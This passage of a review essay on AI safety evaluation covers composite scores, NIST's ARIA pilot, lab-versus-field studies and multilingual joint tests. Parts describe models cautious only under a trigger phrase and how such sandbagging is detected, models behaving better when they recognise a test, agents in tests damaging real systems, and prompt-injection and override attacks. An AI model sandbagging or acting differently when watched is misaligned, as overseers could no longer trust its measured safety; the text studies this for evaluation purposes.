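Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight judgements into an estimate of overall risk. The accounts they drew on treat the properties as necessary for a loss of control, but no validated model specifies how they work together. An average would be a bad substitute because it would let great skill at persuasion offset an inability to self-copy, even if the agent can't do lasting damage without copying itself. Properties can also reinforce each other. A model that recognises when someone is testing it can hide its other abilities, so the results for those abilities can't be taken at face value.

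Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". They mean this as a summary of the evidence, but a reader who sees only the phrase could easily mistake it for the total they decided not to calculate.

### When a total is still useful

Defenders of composite scores can accept most of these criticisms. A hospital choosing among 40 chatbots has to shorten the list somehow. Even the HELM auditors grant that a composite can rank models by overall safety well enough for some purposes, but they reject using it to claim that one model is safer than another on a particular attribute.

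Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, show that a single number can be practical. They fitted a model with a single ability to each of six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. The resulting rankings correlated with the ordinary scores at 0.97 or higher. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but the estimated abilities still spread those models out.

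When a benchmark measures a single ability, testing can also take far fewer prompts. A program can choose each prompt based on the model's earlier replies, as some computerised exams do, and skip those that are too easy or too hard to be informative. On AIR-Bench 2024, six prompts chosen this way from 5,694 ranked new models in almost the same order as the full benchmark, with a correlation of 0.91. On HarmBench, however, 17 prompts chosen this way did no better than 17 picked at random.

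This is compatible with the HarmBench audit. Spagliardi and colleagues compared their rankings with the benchmark's own totals, and a short test can reproduce a total regardless of what it measures. They acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the ranking from all eight benchmarks with a correlation of 0.92, but they advise against treating that ranking as a measure of one property.

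Item response theory can also help testers identify totals they shouldn't trust. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of results, even if its total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, this instruction applied only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Checking for unlikely patterns caught at least 80% of these selective runs, while also flagging 10% of honest models. It caught only 35% of the runs in which a model was cautious about everything, because those results look like an ordinary, safer model's. Also comparing each model with its own earlier results raised the overall detection rate to at least 94%. A model trained to evade such checks might escape detection more often than one that was only given an instruction.

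Whether a total is good enough for ranking depends partly on how much the order changes with the weights. Consider three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Refuses dangerous requests | Answers harmless questions | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| C | 99% | 70% | 84.5% |

A beats B on both tests, so it ranks higher under any weights, even if safety is not a single attribute. A also beats C unless refusals count for more than about 83% of the total. The order of B and C is much less secure, since C overtakes B once refusals count for more than about 53%. A leaderboard could publish the range of ranks each model gets under all the weights the leaderboard's makers consider reasonable. If the ranges hardly overlap, readers can trust the ranking without agreeing on the weights.

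A total safety score is useful for screening if it lets few dangerous models through. To check this, testers could run every component test in full on a sample of chatbots with passing totals and count how many fail badly on at least one. If many do, a minimum score on each component would work better than an average, because a strong result on one test could no longer make up for a dangerous result on another.

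A total meant to represent overall harm needs weights based on how often each failure occurs in use and how much damage it does. The estimates by Yu and colleagues show how such weights might be built, and how uncertain they still are. Researchers could then check whether the total forecasts harm to users of new chatbots as accurately as the separate scores do. If it does, publishing only the total leaves out little that would help forecast harm. The check requires records of what happened to users, which none of these studies has.

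## Do laboratory results predict what happens in use?

To find out whether a laboratory test predicts harm, researchers have to score systems in the laboratory, find out what happens to the people who use those same systems, and compare the results.

A hospital might use a chatbot's test results to predict three things. If the chatbot gives unsafe advice in 5% of test conversations, the hospital might expect about 5% of its patients' conversations to go wrong, after adjusting for how often patients ask such questions. It might expect only that this chatbot will do less harm than one that scored 10%. Or it might take the low figure as a sign that patients will be better off with the chatbot than without it. A test can get the rate wrong and still rank chatbots correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. None of the studies so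 far has both the results for many systems needed to check the ranking and the group of people without a chatbot needed to check the benefit.

### One pilot, three kinds of test

NIST designed ARIA to compare laboratory results with what happens in use. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that a system can do its job well and still contribute to harm, so testers should watch people use it instead of inferring the risk from its accuracy. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Every application had to go through fixed prompts (which NIST calls model testing), red teaming and field testing.

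*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses harmless tasks in place of real risks because NIST won't test with real private data or real instructions for making pathogens.

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Easier access to dangerous information, such as on biological materials |
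| Meal Planner | Fit meals to a person's diet and allergies | Worse performance for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using real places and workable routes | False statements made with confidence |

The stand-ins make field testing possible because revealing the ending of *Friends* harms nobody. But testers must also assume that leaks about a sitcom help predict leaks of dangerous biology, even though developers work hard to make models withhold the biology and have little reason to care about the sitcom. The pilot can't test that assumption because none of its scenarios involves the real danger.

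For the fixed prompts, an engineer typically ran a short script: three messages about *Friends*, eight about a barbecue or five about a trip to Baltimore. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting the meal planner to include an ingredient the user was allergic to. Field testers planned their own meals and trips, chatted for as long as they liked, and then reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Their answers are evidence only of what they intended to do.

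Seven annotators then labelled the 508 conversations. Their judgements were not very consistent. The full report (NIST, 2025) separates "calibrated" annotations from "non-calibrated" ones. Annotators reported a broken rule in 29% of the non-calibrated yes-or-no judgements and 18% of the calibrated ones. The two sets may cover different conversations, but a gap that size could also come from differences in how the annotators judged them.

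### Working out the index

NIST combines the results in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. In the pilot, this is the risk that an application isn't "valid and reliable", meaning roughly that it doesn't do its job properly. The report gives example scores for three applications.

| Test | Rated by | A (travel) | B (TV) | C (meals) |
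|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | Annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming | Red-teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing | Annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing | Users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall score | | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST calculates the overall scores from the rows above them. For each test, it averages the annotators' score and the testers' score, so Application C gets (3.56 + 2.03) ÷ 2 = 2.80 for field testing and about 3.39 for red teaming. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores, which for C is the 6.30 on fixed prompts. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the index takes the maximum at its top level.

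Another rule would have given quite different results.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the three tests (NIST's rule) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |
| Field testing only | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST's rule takes the highest of C's three scores. Averaging them instead cuts C's overall score by a third, and C's field-testing score is less than half of its score under NIST's rule. Taking the highest score stops good results from hiding a dangerous one, but the highest of three uncertain scores will tend to be too high, and Greenberg and colleagues say that C's worst scores came from small samples.

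Using the maximum also means that each application's overall score comes from a different test: red teaming for A, field testing for B and fixed prompts for C. NIST warns readers not to compare the columns, because each covers a different application and task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the pilot scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

Users rated application B riskier than annotators did (5.00 against 3.58) and application C less risky (2.03 against 3.56). The result for B depends on the choice of statistic, because users' field scores are medians and annotators' are means. B's users gave it 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. The median of those scores is 5.00, but the mean is 3.33, slightly below the annotators' score. With means throughout, B's overall score would fall to 3.55 and would come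 from red teaming.

NIST built the scenario around spoilers, but users of application B reported none. They did find the application annoying, which the index counts as risk.

### Why fixed prompts and field tests disagreed

Someone who saw only the fixed-prompt results would have worried too much about Application C, whose score fell from 6.30 to 2.80 in field testing, and too little about Application A, whose score rose from 0.72 to 2.36. Part of the difference arose because annotators scored the field conversations on two extra items, and all three applications scored about 7.4 on one of these, low-value information. But even on the five items that annotators used for both tests, A rose from 0.72 to 2.13, B rose from 2.29 to 2.88, and C fell from 6.30 to 2.84, so the three applications' scores were much closer together in the field than on fixed prompts.

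Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for C's gap. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, C may cope badly with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask a meal planner. The first reason can't explain much of the gap, because annotators who read the field conversations also gave C low scores.

The prompts seem a more likely cause. Seven of the eight ask for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy or a preference for "the more raw, the better", so an application that handled barbecue requests badly would have failed almost every prompt. The eighth message complains that the ingredients don't include cheese, which makes little sense unless the application remembers an earlier recipe. Sending a wider range of meal requests, some on their own and some within a conversation, would show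 whether the topic or the format caused the problem.

Three applications are far too few to estimate how well fixed prompts predict field results in general. The field test was also small, with 19 testers compared with 51 red-teamers. NIST has not oversold the programme, and its *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not for oversight or certification. In September 2026, NIST listed a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, so other organisations may supply larger samples.

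### The public and medical advice

Bean and colleagues made a much larger comparison in their study of medical decisions. From August to October 2024, they used ten scenarios to collect 600 responses for each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) and 600 from people without a chatbot.

Besides naming a relevant condition, the task on which the models alone did so much better than their users, participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose the correct level in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not detectably different from people without a chatbot. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for chatbot users. A benchmark could not have detected this difference because it has no comparison group.

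In the transcripts, models talking with a person mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 94.9% when tested alone. This drop of roughly 26 percentage points occurred because the models didn't get or didn't use the information they needed. Users identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, a further drop of at least 34 points, because they didn't take up correct suggestions.

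Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out something important, and seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. The models' replies included an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. People then listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, barely better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

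Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. A model's score on these questions was largely unrelated to how well people did when they used it on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

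Simulated patients did little better as predictors of real people's results. GPT-4o played each patient, reading the scenario and consulting the chatbot. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They were also oddly uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care. When simulated patients did 10 points better on a scenario, real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing care and no better at naming conditions. This is discouraging for developers who hope to replace field tests with simulated users, although a newer model might play patients more convincingly.

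The study is limited because its participants only imagined their symptoms, and its comparisons with MedQA and with simulated patients rest on ten scenarios per model. Those comparisons show whether scores predict which scenarios will go badly. The study included only three models, too few to establish whether a better-scoring model helps people more. When tested without users, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 at choosing a level of care, yet neither model's users did detectably better than people with no chatbot. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

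### Novices in a biology laboratory

A similar gap appeared in a test of misuse. Language models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, which raised the fear that they could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks related to producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers turned off.

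Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the ratio between the two success rates is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, so the models might have more than doubled a novice's chances without the trial detecting it.

Other results lean towards some benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably do know something useful, as the benchmarks indicated, but a reader who used the benchmarks as a forecast would have expected beginners to achieve far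 more.

The participants' own forecasts were also inaccurate. Over the weeks, people without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people who had one came to think it was less helpful. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The result suggests that a model's benchmark score doesn't translate directly into what a beginner can do in a laboratory with its help. The models tested were from summer 2025, so the result isn't evidence that current ones are harmless.

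### Trials that favour the models

People with medical training sometimes benefit far more from using a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did.

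Students know which findings to pass on and can tell a sensible answer from a silly one, so they may do better at the two points where Bean and colleagues' participants did badly. This is a guess, because the cases and tasks also differed. Training doesn't always help. Bean and colleagues mention an earlier study in which physicians with a model only marginally outperformed physicians without one, and did worse than the model alone.

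A trained user can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects among 46 physicians, who made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions. The invitation didn't tell them that the model's answer or its citations would be wrong in some cases. A benchmark can measure how often a model is wrong but not how often its users will notice. If a model errs in 14% of cases and physicians follow half of its errors, 7% of decisions go wrong because of it. A benchmark would rank a model that errs in 10% of cases higher, but if physicians trust that model so much that they follow 90% of its errors, it causes more wrong decisions, at 9%.

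In one large study, experts and users did agree. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. The experiment was offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Clinicians who read the conversations rated the agents as more thorough than the ordinary chatbot and about equally safe, and people who used the agents more often said they felt prepared. This is encouraging for tests in which experts grade transcripts, although these transcripts came from real users' conversations rather than replies to a fixed list of prompts. Feeling prepared also doesn't mean that people received better treatment, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

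### When a laboratory test exaggerates the danger

Laboratory results overstated how useful models were in the studies of the public and of novices, but they can also overstate how dangerous models are. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise people on how urgently they need care. It found that the feature underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, a result that got wide coverage.

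Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, attribute the chatbot's triage failures to the test's format. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. They wrote 17 scenarios of their own and gave them to five other models, both in this format and as messages a patient might type.

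| Model | Correct, exam style | Correct, patient style |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 71.2% |

When the messages sounded like they came from patients instead of an exam, the average score rose by only 6.4 points, but the order of the models changed. Claude Opus 4.6 went from fourth to first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from last to third, while the gap between best and worst shrank from 16 points to under 6. A buyer who relied on the exam-style scores would have overestimated how much the models differed on the patient-like messages.

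In a case of severe asthma, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct answers to 25, and both Claude models got all 25 right in either format. Some models could therefore be marked as making a dangerous mistake in the original format even though they would have given a patient sound advice.

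This is a weaker defence of ChatGPT Health than it may seem. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get access to the product, so they tested five other models, two of which also graded the free-text answers. When the researchers removed the exam instructions from the original test's prompts, some models improved and others got worse. Even in the patient style, almost three in ten answers were wrong. The "patients" were researchers writing single messages, so the study leaves out the problems that Bean and colleagues found when ordinary people wrote the messages. The 51.6% is a poor estimate of what happens in use, but nobody has yet produced a good one.

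### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models can detectably change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, and they consider the exam-style instructions an unmistakable sign of a test. Their own experiment can't show that recognition mattered, because removing the four answer letters also changed what the models were able to say.

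If a model gives safer answers when it detects a test, its test results will overstate its safety. For example, a medicines chatbot might give unsafe advice in 2% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 8% of those it classifies as real. If it detects three-quarters of the test conversations, the tester will measure a rate of 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 8% = 3.5%, less than half the 8% that patients will encounter.

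Testers can disguise a test, for instance by replaying conversations from real users, though a capable model may still detect it. They can also send the same requests with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the answers. Finding no difference is reassuring only if the model did not recognise the disguised requests as a test. The most direct check comes after release, when a company can apply the same grader to test conversations and to a sample of real ones on the same subjects. If the model does worse in the real ones, either it behaved better in the laboratory because it was being tested or the test conversations were too easy.

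An agent that mistakes the real world for a test poses a different danger. If it believes it is attacking a simulated network, it has no reason to hold back, and it can damage real systems if someone has accidentally connected that network to the internet. Tests reached real systems in 2026, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Such incidents are strong evidence that a model can do harm outside the laboratory, but they don't reliably show how often it would, because testers had given the agents difficult technical tasks that few ordinary users would set. It also matters whether an agent knew it had left the exercise, since one that didn't know might have stopped if it had, while one that knew might not stop anywhere. Investigators have to judge this from the agent's record, but what an agent wrote doesn't prove why it acted.

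### A study that could settle the question

The missing study would score many chatbots in the laboratory and then follow the people who use them. For the medicines chatbot, researchers could recruit adults with toothache and no danger signs, as in the trial described earlier, and randomly give each person one of 30 chatbots or none. Before the first participant started, the researchers would publish each chatbot's results on fixed prompts, red teaming, simulated patients and a small field test, along with the harm they expected it to cause.

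The number of chatbots matters most in this design. A correlation of 0.7 between laboratory failures and unsafe courses of action would be impressive, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.91 with 12 chatbots and from about 0.45 to 0.85 with 30. The chatbots should also come from many developers, since related models provide less evidence.

Each chatbot also needs enough users. If about 20% of people follow an unsafe course, 400 users per chatbot would pin down each chatbot's rate to within a standard error of 2 percentage points. The noise in those rates weakens any correlation:

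measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the harm rates)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between the measured rates that reflects real differences. If the chatbots' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and the measurement error is 2 points, reliability is 4² ÷ (4² + 2²) = 0.8. A true correlation of 0.7 would then be measured as about 0.63, which is tolerable. Testing 30 chatbots with 400 users each would take 12,000 people, plus perhaps 1,000 without a chatbot to show whether any of the 30 leaves people better off.

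Both of the hard practical steps have been done before. The visit-preparation study randomly assigned people within an app they already used. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, where researchers built a chatbot into the appointment system and linked patients' use of it to their administrative and clinical records. With records like these, researchers could see who went to hospital without having to ask patients.

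The researchers could use 20 of the chatbots to work out how laboratory results relate to harm, and then try to predict the harm from the other ten. If fixed prompts predicted harm as well as the small field test did, hospitals could use fixed prompts and save money. If only the field test predicted harm, a benchmark score alone would be a poor reason to buy a chatbot. The researchers should disguise a random half of the laboratory prompts as ordinary messages, to see whether that half predicts harm better. They would also have to repeat the study with later models, since developers may train on the benchmark.

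An ethics committee would insist that the study exclude any chatbot that did very badly in the laboratory. That would narrow the range of scores, making a real link between laboratory results and results in use harder to detect, and the study could not show that the excluded chatbots would have hurt anyone. It would still show whether laboratory scores predict which passable chatbots do better in use, and hospitals are usually choosing between passable chatbots.

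## Who decides what counts as safe, and what countries have agreed

The study of 30 chatbots could show which laboratory test best predicts harm, but its researchers would first have to decide which harms to record. If they recorded only hospital admissions, they would miss someone who spent a week in pain because a chatbot refused to discuss painkillers.

Testers disagree about methods and about which harms count as safety problems, and evidence helps much more with the methods. Whether a test of single messages misses most unsafe conversations is a factual question, and Jamil and Schmitt answered it for eight models. But if researchers measured exactly how often chatbots repeat false claims about vaccines and how many people skip a vaccine as a result, two governments could accept the results and still disagree about whether a safety institute should treat such claims as a safety problem.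 A government that had thought the problem trivial might change its mind, but one that regards any official list of false claims as censorship probably would not.

American and Japanese officials differ over which risks AI safety covers. CAISI's mandate singles out cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and under the AI Action Plan, NIST is to drop misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. J-AISI's testing guide includes misinformation, fairness and environmental damage. According to 日本時事新聞, the benchmark project that Sekine leads, now called JAI-Trust, has separate groups for bias, false information and the risks of talking with AI. J-AISI says that the scope of AI safety varies between countries and that the United States has widened it to include national security, but the American list has become shorter in other respects.

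### Who controls a benchmark

The makers of a benchmark also choose which harms count, although nobody elected them to do so. Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that this gives the makers of popular benchmarks power over the whole field. Developers train models to do well on these tests because high scores bring customers, citations and trust. Researchers who care about something else, such as how models behave in less common languages, must pursue the same scores or risk being ignored. Buyers, journalists and the public mostly have to trust the scores without checking them.

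Branford and Kraft borrow their terms from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five "faces" of oppression. They find four of them in benchmarking. Many researchers work to improve scores whose benefits go mainly to large companies (exploitation), and those who can't afford to compete are overlooked (marginalisation). Researchers and users take part on terms they can't change (powerlessness), and one group's idea of a good answer is treated as universal (cultural imperialism). They call the injustice "avoidable" because the most powerful companies could change the system and have not done so, but they don't accuse most benchmark makers of bad faith.

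Branford and Kraft's examples vary in strength. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and the funding stayed secret until OpenAI announced a model that did well on it. That was a serious conflict of interest, but it gave OpenAI no power to decide which answers were correct. A better example for safety is toxic language, which so many researchers score with Google's Perspective API that one company's classifier became the accepted standard. Branford and Kraft also cite Kraft's earlier study of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which contained too many questions about men and Western places. These examples don't show how much benchmarks change what developers build. Developers might neglect less profitable languages even if every benchmark included them.

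Testers can share a test only if somebody sets a definition, as Jamil and Schmitt did for the eight models they compared. The Japanese companies that tried J-AISI's tool wanted more shared standards. If every group used its own definition, no single group would have much power, but a hospital couldn't compare two chatbots. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards, but they object to standards that the people affected can't contest, and to treating a test made for one purpose as a measure of safety everywhere.

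Yu and colleagues found 210 safety benchmarks to review, so many rival definitions of safety already exist. Anyone who dislikes one benchmark can use another or publish a new one. This weakens the charge that a few makers monopolise testing, but critics can still object that a few have too much influence, because companies only ever mention a handful of benchmarks in their announcements.

### Who should take part

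Some companies and researchers already invite the public to help. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two models and vote for the one they prefer, and some red-teaming events are open to volunteers. Branford and Kraft repeat an earlier criticism that companies use such schemes to collect free labour while calling them democratic. The volunteers can't change the questions or argue about what makes a reply good. Voting is also flawed as a safety test, because the woman with the abscess might well prefer a reply that gives her the dose and doesn't mention the hospital.

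Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where the people affected by a system can debate its tests and challenge the results. They also want the tests repeated regularly, for each use and each place. A hospital could do this for the medicines chatbot, but its results would be hard to compare with another hospital's, and a small clinic couldn't afford the work. Hospitals could still compare some results if they all used a common set of questions and scored their local questions separately.

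Physicians and patients could also divide the job. Physicians can estimate how many people would delay care if a model refused to answer and how many would take a wrong dose if it answered. They have no special authority on how many delays are as bad as one overdose. A panel of patients could decide that after hearing the estimates, and the benchmark's makers could promise to publish their reasons if they overruled the panel.

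A panel needs checking too. The organisers could draw two panels at random from the same population, give both the same evidence and see whether they choose the same rule. If the panels disagreed, the choice would depend on who happened to be selected, and neither panel could claim to speak for patients in general.

What the participants can change also matters. Almost 500 people attended JAI-Trust's public event in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, but listening to a presentation doesn't give anyone a say in the result.

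### A safety test in ten languages

Governments face the same questions when they test together. The International Network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language exercise and lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States. The English test had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes translated all or part of it into nine other languages, including Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute, which led the exercise, sent the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model and speakers of each language graded the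 replies.

Human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Replies in other languages were usually slightly less safe than those in English, by at most about 10 to 15 percentage points. Some individual gaps were much wider. Attacks that try to override a model's instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, replies in English scored lower than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Both models are now old, and the institutes were more interested in learning how to run such a test than in the scores.

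The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over replies in which the model began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. The two verdicts on the abscess reply differ for much the same reason.

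The Japanese team published enough detail to show that the automated grader was too lenient. Across 800 replies in Japanese, people found 111 unacceptable. The automated grader flagged 52 of these, missed 59, and flagged no others. The team considers it promising as a screening tool, which is generous, because a tester who relied on it alone would have reported a failure rate of 6.5% instead of 13.9%. The human graders could also see the automated grades, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the real disagreement could be larger.

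Some graders objected to the definition itself. Under the shared guidelines, a reply explaining how to make fake news videos of a public figure was acceptable because it came with a warning. The Canadian who graded the Cantonese replies followed the rule but found it questionable. In another case, the English and French graders read similar replies about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought they were detailed enough to act on.

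### What a translation can lose

A request that is harmful in one country can be harmless in another, even when it is translated accurately. One prompt about misuse involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese replies by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired at the start of 2016, so a reply that helped copy it would not have been wrong. Prompts about antibiotics would raise a similar problem, because some countries let pharmacists supply certain antibiotics without a doctor's prescription.

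Vij and colleagues also report that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat "no" can seem rude. In Farsi, the automated grader missed refusals unless they came at the beginning of the reply, so it would have underestimated how often the models declined. The translators had also used formal Farsi, which is very different from the informal Farsi people may use when chatting with a model.

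Models don't always answer in the language of the question. One replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. A person who can't read English would understand neither the harmful detail nor the warning. A model can also pass a safety test because it misunderstood the prompt. One French prompt used a simple cipher to hide a question about the Moon landing, to test whether the model would break a rule against discussing space travel. The model deciphered it as a question about the largest country in the world, and the reply passed.

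*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller test of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts from HarmBench, but 35 of its 375 replies were unsafe when the same prompts were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 English prompts, the true rate of unsafe replies in English could be as high as about 4%, which is still well below the 9.3% in the other languages. A small model graded the replies, so some of the 35 may be grading errors, and the grader may have missed other unsafe replies.

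Testers can avoid part of this by having native speakers write the prompts from scratch, with local laws, names and habits in mind. But then a difference in results between two languages might come from the prompts instead of the model. A test could include both kinds of prompt and report them separately, using the translated ones to compare languages and the local ones to find dangers that a translation would miss.

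### Testing agents together

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, which involved the same nine members. The British institute led the tests of cyberattacks, and Singapore's led those of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In Singapore's part, two agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained hidden instructions from an attacker, or were easy to mishandle. For example, an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one tweet included a password.

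Human graders passed one agent on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. The agents did not do harm in every task they failed, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in that kind of failure. Each agent tried each task once, so a 46% pass rate in a single language has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

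Two language models also graded the agents, and they did badly. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. People's overall pass rate was highest in English, at about 40%, so a program that failed every task would have disagreed with them at most about 40% of the time in any language. The weaker grader did no better than that in its worst language. Both graders tended to have the most trouble with Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They also made some obvious mistakes, such as treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

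People also disagreed among themselves, sometimes about what counts as a leak. They couldn't settle whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name, and using a better grading model would not resolve that. Singapore and South Korea then ran a follow-up on 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. Their joint report from June 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, again warns that grades can differ because people see a task and its context differently.

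The members did not have equal control over these tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined what each institute did, using the published records of all three exercises, in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", because Kenya could add risks to the test but couldn't decide how to judge them.

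Poverty doesn't fully explain the gap, since there is no record of Canada running models in any exercise either. The records can't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a bigger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to analyse and publish the results. That would let Kenya check for itself why the graders struggled with Kiswahili.

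### What the members agreed

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agree that evaluators should:

- state what an evaluation is for
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the test conditions to its purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its usual one
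- check the quality of their results
- describe each evaluation separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them
- give estimates of uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

Evaluators in Washington and Tokyo could follow all eight points while testing for entirely different harms. The last point comes closest to saying what to test for, because it requires testers to consider people whom an English test leaves out. But it doesn't specify which languages to test in, or what to do when two cultures disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

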